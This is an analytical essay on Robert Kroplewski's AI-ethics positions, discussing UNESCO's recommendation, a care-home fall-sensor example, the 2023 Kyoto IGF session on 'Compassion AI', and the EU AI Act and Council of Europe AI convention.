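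The same compass wording also appears in the first paragraph of the final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The final text asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the same clause of the draft. The draft's preamble had also warned against AI strategies guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition, a warning that would have fit poorly with "Trust can be sold". The adopted version asks only that ethical principles guide national strategies.

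Kroplewski is listed as a member of UNESCO's expert group, so he may have been citing a text he helped to write. The consultation on its first version produced more than 50,000 comments, and the draft does not indicate who proposed the compass. Kroplewski used its three values to settle conflicts, which seems to be his own addition. The UNESCO paragraph makes them a general basis for judging AI and does not mention conflicts. He returned to the three values in Kyoto in 2023.

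An invented case shows how far they go. A care home has two staff on duty at night for 40 residents. One resident, Mrs Nowak, is 84 and clear-headed. She has fallen twice, and the second time she lay on the floor for three hours. The home wants to put a camera in her bedroom, with software that calls the staff when someone falls. Her son is in favour, but she does not want a camera where she undresses.

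| Option | Dignity | Well-being | Protection from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with video that staff can watch | Staff can see her undress | Quick help, but she feels watched | Strong |
| Sensor that sends an alarm but no pictures | Less intrusive | Quick help, with some false alarms | Probably almost as strong |
| No device; staff look in every two hours | Respects her refusal, but she may lie helpless after a fall | The visits wake her | Weak |

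The compass helps rule out the camera. The sensor protects nearly as well and is much less intrusive, so the camera is worse for dignity and has little advantage otherwise. If Mrs Nowak accepts the sensor, the problem is solved.

Suppose she refuses the sensor as well. Protection from harm is a reason to install it, dignity is a reason to respect her decision, and well-being could support either choice. A home that puts dignity first would not install the sensor and would accept that she might die after a fall, while one that puts protection first would overrule her. Kroplewski's slide lists the three values without ranking them, so both homes could claim to have followed the compass.

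A rule that no gain in efficiency may override dignity helps only a little. It stops the home from installing the sensor to save a night nurse's wages, but preventing a broken hip is more than an efficiency gain. Dignity can also be a reason for either choice, because lying on the floor for three hours is undignified too. If Mrs Nowak had severe dementia and could not understand the choice, even a rule that always put dignity first would not give a clear answer.

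A fixed ranking is not obviously better, because if protection always came first, the home could put cameras in every bathroom. It would be more practical to add a procedure that sets out who decides, which less intrusive options the home must try first, and when it must review the decision. If a resident understands the risk and still refuses, her decision should probably settle the matter, though this does not follow from the three tests.

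Metzinger wrote in his 2019 slides that there can be situations in which "no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available". This is a deeper difficulty for a compass for compromises, which can only help if an acceptable compromise exists. The deleted red lines were meant for cases where none does, such as a government that wants to score all its citizens, even if it proposes a mild version.

### Can AI think, and do people understand it?

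In the lecture, Kroplewski wrote that AI processes information but, despite appearances, cannot think. He also saw no noticeable progress in people's understanding of how AI works.

The first claim now looks wrong if thinking means reasoning through hard problems. By late 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most people would call this thinking if a human did it. Kroplewski also wrote that a robot could not form a real social relationship outside very precise limits, even with software that learns. Those limits have largely gone, since chatbots now talk about almost anything, but whether anyone can have a "real" relationship with one depends on what "real" means.

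As evidence, Kroplewski quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as declaring AI dead because nobody had made progress in understanding human intelligence. Kroplewski called this a current statement, but he dated it to 2006. It is also irrelevant, because engineers can build a machine that reasons well without first understanding how people reason.

He may have meant something else by "thinking". On the same slide he quoted Włodzimierz Sedlak, a Polish priest and scientist, who held that consciousness is a new quality and not just the sum of sensory information. If thinking requires consciousness, solving mathematical problems proves neither that AI thinks nor that it doesn't. Philosophers in Poland were still debating the differences between people and machines in 2025, when Stacewicz's collection *Ethical Aspects of AI* opened with an essay by Roman Krzanowski and Paweł Polak called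 "Machines Are Not Like Us". Kroplewski's claim is therefore wrong about what AI can do, but the question of what, if anything, AI experiences remains unresolved.

His second claim is harder to test because he did not specify whose understanding he meant. Public awareness is high. Digital Poland's *Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports a survey in which 95% of respondents had heard of AI, but it raises the question of whether they understand it. In July 2019, a month before Kroplewski's interview, NASK surveyed 1,000 Polish internet users about their awareness of AI and trust in it for *Sztuczna inteligencja w społeczeństwie i gospodarce*. Comparing levels of awareness would not settle whether he was right, because someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing why it makes things up. A fair test would be to ask similar groups of people the same factual questions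 several years apart.

Researchers can now trace some of the internal steps by which a language model reaches an answer, which they could barely do in 2020, so Kroplewski's claim of "no noticeable progress" is too strong as applied to them. But the models have also become much larger and more capable, and nobody can fully explain how they work. The gap between what AI does and what people understand about it has probably widened, so a weaker version of his claim, that understanding is not keeping up, is still plausible.

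### How much of the autonomy argument survives

These two claims led to the lecture's main point, that the relation between human autonomy and the automatic working of learning machines "remains the central challenge" in developing AI for human self-determination and the prosperity of societies. On another slide, Kroplewski added "freedom of innovation" and "the autonomy and creativity of people" to the HLEG's three standards of lawful, ethical and robust AI.

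Autonomy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *Odpowiedzialne innowacje*, an introduction to machine morality from a Polish research institute, cites Kant's idea of autonomy as the human ability to set moral norms for oneself. It also describes giving machines autonomy by handing decisions over to them, and one of its examples of a household robot is the Roomba vacuum cleaner. A Roomba can choose its route around a chair but cannot judge whether cleaning is worthwhile. Kroplewski's title avoids the confusion by contrasting human autonomy with automation.

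The argument holds even if AI can think, and better AI makes the concern more serious, if anything. People have much less reason to overrule software that is usually right than software that makes silly mistakes, and after some years they may no longer be able to. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, told Sztuczna Inteligencja in October 2019 that "the danger of enfeeblement is real". A doctor who has accepted a program's diagnosis 5,000 times in a row may still have the legal power to reject the next one, but she may have lost the skill to know when she should.

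Limited understanding matters more to the argument, although not everyone needs to understand AI in general. Mrs Nowak needs to know what the sensor records, who gets the alarm, and how to switch it off, but not how a neural network works. That standard is much easier to meet than public understanding of AI, and a care home could meet it now.

The word "versus" in the title is too strong, because automation can also increase autonomy. If the sensor lets Mrs Nowak keep her own room and lock her door at night, she has more control over her life than if a nurse came in every two hours. Her autonomy depends on whether she can refuse the sensor, or change her mind later, without losing her place or her care.

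The link to prosperity is the least secure part of Kroplewski's argument. He gives no evidence for it on his slide, and a country could grow richer while its citizens lost control over decisions about them. In 2021 Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that China's system might prove more efficient, and that its citizens might quietly accept it because many things worked better. If he is right, people in Europe would have to defend autonomy for its own sake, perhaps at the expense of some prosperity, and could not count on it to bring the economic benefits that trust was expected to bring in the interview.

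## International rules and Compassion AI: the Kyoto session of 2023

In 2019 and 2020, Kroplewski had treated competition as a way to spread ethical AI, but by October 2023 he was complaining about it. Opening a session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto, he said there were now many papers on how to use AI responsibly, but the competition continued. He hoped that "Compassion AI" could fill the gaps in the existing principles.

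Kroplewski moderated the 90-minute session, so he spoke mostly in introductions, short replies and a closing appeal. There are two rough transcripts. IGF's captions have AI ethics stuck in "unitarianism", while the Digital Watch transcript has "utilitarianism", which makes much more sense. But Digital Watch wrongly credits Kroplewski with asking 3,500 people what a world that works for everyone would look like. Marc Buckley, a campaigner for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), had asked them, but technical faults stopped him from presenting their answers.

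### From utilitarianism to care

Kroplewski began with an "asymmetry" between the ethics of trustworthy AI and how organisations deploy it. He thought they still followed utilitarianism in practice, meaning that "we can exploit any resources and scale our business model".

Philosophers use the word "utilitarian" differently from Kroplewski. Utilitarianism judges an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, so a utilitarian company would have to count the losses of the people whose work or data it used. Kroplewski was objecting to growth that disregards such losses. Digital Watch's machine-written summary replaces his definition with the textbook one, "the greatest overall benefit", which turns his complaint about business into an objection to a moral theory.

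He then described how thinking about AI had developed. At first, anybody could do anything technically possible. Trust later became the main theme of international recommendations. Policymakers started with control and supervision, especially human oversight, and moved on to stewardship, which he called "something more than governing". They had not yet reached care, and he thought Kyoto might be a good moment to start talking about compassion.

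He did not define these stages, but the fall sensor in Mrs Nowak's care home can illustrate them. Control means that a nurse can overrule a false alarm or switch the sensor off. Stewardship would make somebody responsible for the sensor throughout its life, including after the manufacturer stops updating it. Care might mean asking whether Mrs Nowak is lonelier now that the nurses visit less. Compassion might add a duty to act on the answer, but it is hard to see what else it would add.

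Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who had worked on UNESCO's recommendation, came closest to filling this gap. In a recorded talk, she distinguished a negative duty to do no harm from a positive duty to protect vulnerable people from it. To respect privacy, for example, developers would have to share data responsibly with third parties and give people access to their own records.

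An inspector could check whether a company had done these things, which is a big advantage over a general appeal to compassion. But EU data protection law already gives people access to their data, so on this reading compassion may not add much to good regulation. Kroplewski welcomed her emphasis on "positive liberty", the ability to take control of one's life rather than just being left alone.

### What international cooperation was for

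Kroplewski surveyed work by the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, the Council of Europe and NATO, whose standards were meant to let its members share data and algorithms. He also mentioned talks between the EU and the United States on supply chains, microelectronics and whether to aim for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI.

He presented all this work as moving in one direction, but the organisations have different aims. A NATO standard could help allied armies work together without helping a woman whose benefit claim a computer has scored 87. The survey is better evidence that the organisations were active than that they agreed on a purpose.

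One of the two aims he took from this work was that AI should benefit people and the planet "in conjunction", which he credited to the OECD. If an AI system speeds up cancer diagnosis but its data centre uses so much water that a nearby river runs low, the principle requires counting both effects. However, a strict version would rule out almost all AI, because nearly every data centre does some environmental harm. A looser version needs a way to weigh the benefit to patients against the harm to rivers, and Kroplewski did not offer one.

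His other aim was to include small firms, scientists and policymakers, so that AI would not be only for "giants". He described unequal access to knowledge, computing power, experience and participation. Poland's AI policy was based on similar reasoning, which he now applied to the whole world. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, estimated that fewer than ten places in the world could build the leading systems.

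Inclusion would give small countries and companies more say, but it would not make them act kindly. A start-up with ten employees can misuse data as readily as a large company can. Kroplewski's case for inclusion is therefore mainly about distributing power and profit, and does little to close the gap between ethics and practice that he began with.

In 2020, Kroplewski had divided the world into civilisations with different values. In Kyoto, he called for "intercultural exchanging" of values and assets, and for "oneness in diversity". This view was more cooperative and more useful for writing international rules.

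### The two binding instruments

Kroplewski thought the EU's AI Act would probably be the world's first binding AI instrument, followed by the Council of Europe's convention. He was right about the order in Europe but overlooked China, whose rules on generative AI had taken effect two months before he spoke.

At the time, it was less clear that the European rules would survive. Grobelnik recalled that most of the international work had started in 2018 or 2019, when AI was moving more slowly, and that ChatGPT had then "confused" the regulators, especially those drafting binding texts. The United States and Canada had instead obtained voluntary promises from selected technology companies, an arrangement he compared to a handshake.

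The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to Euronews' *Czy regulacja sprawi, że UE stanie się najbardziej zaufaną potęgą* (2025). It bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. The rules take effect in stages, with the bans applying since February 2025 and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models since August 2025.

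Most of the remaining rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 and in others until August 2028. These systems include software that helps decide who gets public benefits, so the proposal would delay the parts of the Act that would most help the mother with the score of 87.

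The Act applies directly in Poland, but Poland has to decide who will enforce it. In a September impact assessment, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2025) concluded that this needed a separate statute, partly because Polish law did not yet regulate the use of AI systems. Some of the national arrangements had been due by 2 August, so Poland was already late. The bill was to create a commission for the development and safety of AI. A discussion of it on Radio Kraków raised the question of whether national institutions are already archaic compared with what AI brings, which is a good argument for the cooperation Kroplewski wanted.

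The Council of Europe convention has moved more slowly. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, gives his personal account in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). The negotiators had a first draft in the summer of 2022 and finished in March 2024. The Council of Europe adopted the text that May and opened it for signature in September.

By May 2025 the convention had 15 signatories, counting the EU as one. They included the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. But it comes into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and this had not yet happened when Finke spoke.

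A Polish expert helped to prepare the convention, but Poland will not sign or ratify it separately, because the EU signed for all 27 of its member states. Poland's obligations under the convention therefore depend on the EU.

The convention covers AI systems from design to retirement. Its principles include dignity, autonomy, equality, privacy and accountability. People must generally be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system and have an effective way to complain about it. Finke admitted that the principles were abstract and said the negotiators didn't have enough time to write more specific rules. He saw the text as a starting point for national laws.

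The convention is weakest on the problem Kroplewski complained about. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", so a government could leave much of the business world to softer rules.

The Council of Europe also has a method for assessing AI systems, HUDERIA, which is optional for states. According to Murielle Popa Fabre, an adviser on AI policy who spoke alongside Finke, it brings together the people who will deal with a system and examines its effects on them. In the care home, this would mean asking Mrs Nowak and the night staff before buying the sensor. That is closer to "care" than anything in the binding rules, and it doesn't require the software to feel or imitate compassion.

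### Four versions of compassion

The Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance (GAIA), which Kroplewski later headed, was mainly responsible for the session. Its co-founder Edward Pyrek said he and others had created it in 2020 and announced it in 2021, which probably explains why Second Renaissance gives the date as 2021. The panellists all supported compassionate AI but meant different things by it.

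| Speaker | What compassion means | What to build |
|---|---|---|
| Kroplewski | A step beyond empathy, both an understanding and an activity | A charter and a network to support it |
| Edward Pyrek, GAIA | The value that all religions and cultures share | Decentralised AI, and a tool that teaches people compassion |
| David Hanson, Hanson Robotics | The appreciation of life in all its diversity | AI that strengthens human caring, and a shared "AI commons" |
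| Marko Grobelnik, Jožef Stefan Institute | Empathy, positive values and good social ties | A software layer that steers other systems |

Pyrek had first looked for a global ethics but found that ethics varied with culture and religion. Compassion seemed to be the common element. GAIA then set up "Virtual Florence", a group of experts in business, technology, science and spirituality, which wrote a definition of compassion and a model for compassionate AI. The model included human fear because the group thought fear of AI was stopping people from acting.

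Kroplewski explained the model more clearly than Pyrek had, as Pyrek acknowledged. Kroplewski interpreted it as having two purposes, to turn people's fear into compassion and to redesign AI so that it could express compassion. These are very different projects. A game that teaches teenagers to treat each other better needs no breakthrough in AI ethics, but a compassionate system for deciding benefit claims might.

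People who share a value can still disagree about how to act on it. A doctor who helps a dying patient end her life and a priest who begs the doctor not to may both be acting out of compassion. Pyrek also wanted AI to be decentralised, which makes it harder to keep compassionate, because if anyone can run and change a copy, somebody will probably remove the compassion.

His hopes and fears for AI went further than Kroplewski's. He thought AI could become a tool of mass destruction, but also that it could help end war, disease and climate change if it was decentralised and compassionate. He attributed the slow progress on the SDGs to a lack of compassion. Money, competing interests and honest disagreement about methods are at least equally plausible explanations, and he gave no evidence against them.

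Hanson, whose company made the humanoid robot Sophia, was more cautious about the technology. He said the language models of the time did not care about anyone, although users could prompt them to behave as if they did. He wanted AI to help people care more, and thought machines might eventually be able to care too. He also proposed that people license their data to a shared pool and benefit from the result, so that no single company or government controlled it.

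### Grobelnik's compassion layer

Kroplewski asked Grobelnik whether engineers could define principles of compassion for an AI system. Grobelnik thought this was possible for the first time in the history of AI, because language models could imitate an understanding of text well enough.

He imagined compassion as a mathematical operator, a rule that turns an input into an output. Engineers would build it as a layer on top of existing software, where it would guide the decisions underneath. He thought this was already feasible. Companies were doing a little of it, he said, through "red teaming", in which people look for harmful requests so that the company can block them. His layer would have broader social and philosophical values built in.

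Suppose the benefits office adds such a layer. The scoring software proposes to stop the payments of the mother who scored 87. The layer reads the proposal and her file before anything happens, and it could then do one of three things:

- rewrite the letter in a kinder tone and let the payments stop
- keep the payments going until a caseworker has heard her side
- cancel the decision because she has two children to feed.

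Each of these could pass as compassionate. The first is the cheapest and does the least for her. The third may be unfair to claimants without children and may exceed the office's legal powers. Grobelnik listed the ingredients of compassion as empathy, positive values and the "tissue" that holds society together, but gave no rule for choosing between such outcomes. He also did not explain who would set the values, whether the layer could overrule an official, or how anyone would test it.

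His timing was good, since AI systems now reason far better than they did in 2023 and a layer that reads a file and comments on it is easy to build. A definition is still missing, and better models do not supply one. An office might use the layer as an excuse to keep a bad scoring system, because the final letters would look humane.

Kroplewski agreed with Grobelnik that compassionate AI was possible and said that the results of their earlier international work could develop in that direction. He did not endorse the layer in particular.

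### The sheep, the developers and the children

A Polish government official in the audience asked where compassion ends. He asked whether it would be compassionate to use AI to alter a sheep's genetics to cure cancer in humans, when this would help the humans but not the sheep.

Nobody gave him a direct answer. Kroplewski replied that people first had to work on their own compassion, and that animals mattered because the OECD's principle linked people and the planet. He recalled a "very deep conversation" at the OECD about whether humans, AI or something in between should come first. Pyrek suggested that AI might one day create a "super compassion" that would lead to a different answer.

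Hanson's reply was the most helpful. He pointed out that research ethics boards already weigh the costs and benefits of animal experiments, and that better computer simulations might one day make some experiments unnecessary. A working simulation would remove the conflict, but without one, someone still has to weigh the sheep's suffering against the patients' lives. His answer therefore relied on something much closer to what philosophers mean by utilitarianism than the problem Kroplewski had called by that name.

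A participant from the OECD asked whether AI's compassion was limited by that of the people who make it, particularly those with enough money to do so. Grobelnik said yes, though he expected power to become less concentrated. His answer needs some qualification, because a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and may well respond to a grieving user more kindly than its developers would. But the developers still decide what the product is for. A company that earns money from every extra hour of use can give its chatbot a compassionate manner and still design it to keep lonely people talking.

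A Polish specialist in child protection asked how children could have a voice, given that generative AI can produce sexual images of them. Hanson answered that the world needed "strong guardians" with a record of good work, who would protect children and help them take part. He did not say who would choose the guardians or what they could do to a company that ignored them. Criminal law and technical safeguards would protect children sooner than guardians would.

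A woman returned to Kroplewski's opening complaint, asking how American companies could get better incentives and whether the United States could stop requiring quarterly earnings reports. Such a reform might change the behaviour of companies that pursue growth at any cost. Kroplewski replied only that the United States seemed to have begun a similar process, and moved on because time was short.

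### The charter that was due in a year

Kroplewski ended with two proposals. The first was to "prioritize" UNESCO's recommendation "over the SDG agenda" while revising that agenda to include the ethical use of technology. In its summary, Digital Watch interpreted this to mean that AI ethics should outrank the goals on poverty, hunger and health. In the written version on IGF's session page, the proposal is to revise the SDG agenda and give priority "in it" to the recommendation and to well-being. He almost certainly wanted to add AI ethics to the goals without demoting the others.

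His second proposal was an "AI Compassion Bridge Charter", which would connect existing resolutions and recommendations and fill the gaps between them. He invited individuals and international organisations to help write it, and wanted it within a year. The idea may have come partly from Tom Eddington, an American panellist. Earlier in the session, Eddington had called for an AI charter to guide businesses, modelled on the Earth Charter, a declaration of environmental principles. Kroplewski's description of compassion as appreciation of other people also resembled Hanson's.

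A charter could be useful if it contained duties like those in Ruttkamp-Bloem's talk. If it only declared that AI should be compassionate, companies could sign it as easily as they had accepted trustworthy AI, and it would add to the many papers Kroplewski had complained about at the start.

GAIA does not appear to have published the charter by its October 2024 deadline or since. Manage Virtually's *Meeting Summary* (2025), a report on a talk Pyrek gave that June, still introduced him as GAIA's "Visionary Officer", so the organisation continued for some time at least. Instytut Sobieskiego credits Kroplewski as co-author of the "CompassionAI project", but he seems to have said little about it in public after Kyoto.

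Kailash Satyarthi, the Indian campaigner against child labour who shared the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, is a better-known advocate of the general idea. In *The world needs compassionate artificial intelligence*, he argues that ethics and law are indispensable but cannot by themselves change the outlook of the people who build AI. Like Kroplewski, he distinguishes compassion from empathy. His movement ran a session on the subject in Geneva in July 2026, and ITU's *Beyond Ethics and Regulation* (2026) gives his definition of compassion as "mindful and pragmatic problem-solving". This is more practical than most of the definitions in Kyoto, but it would not settle what to do about the sheep.
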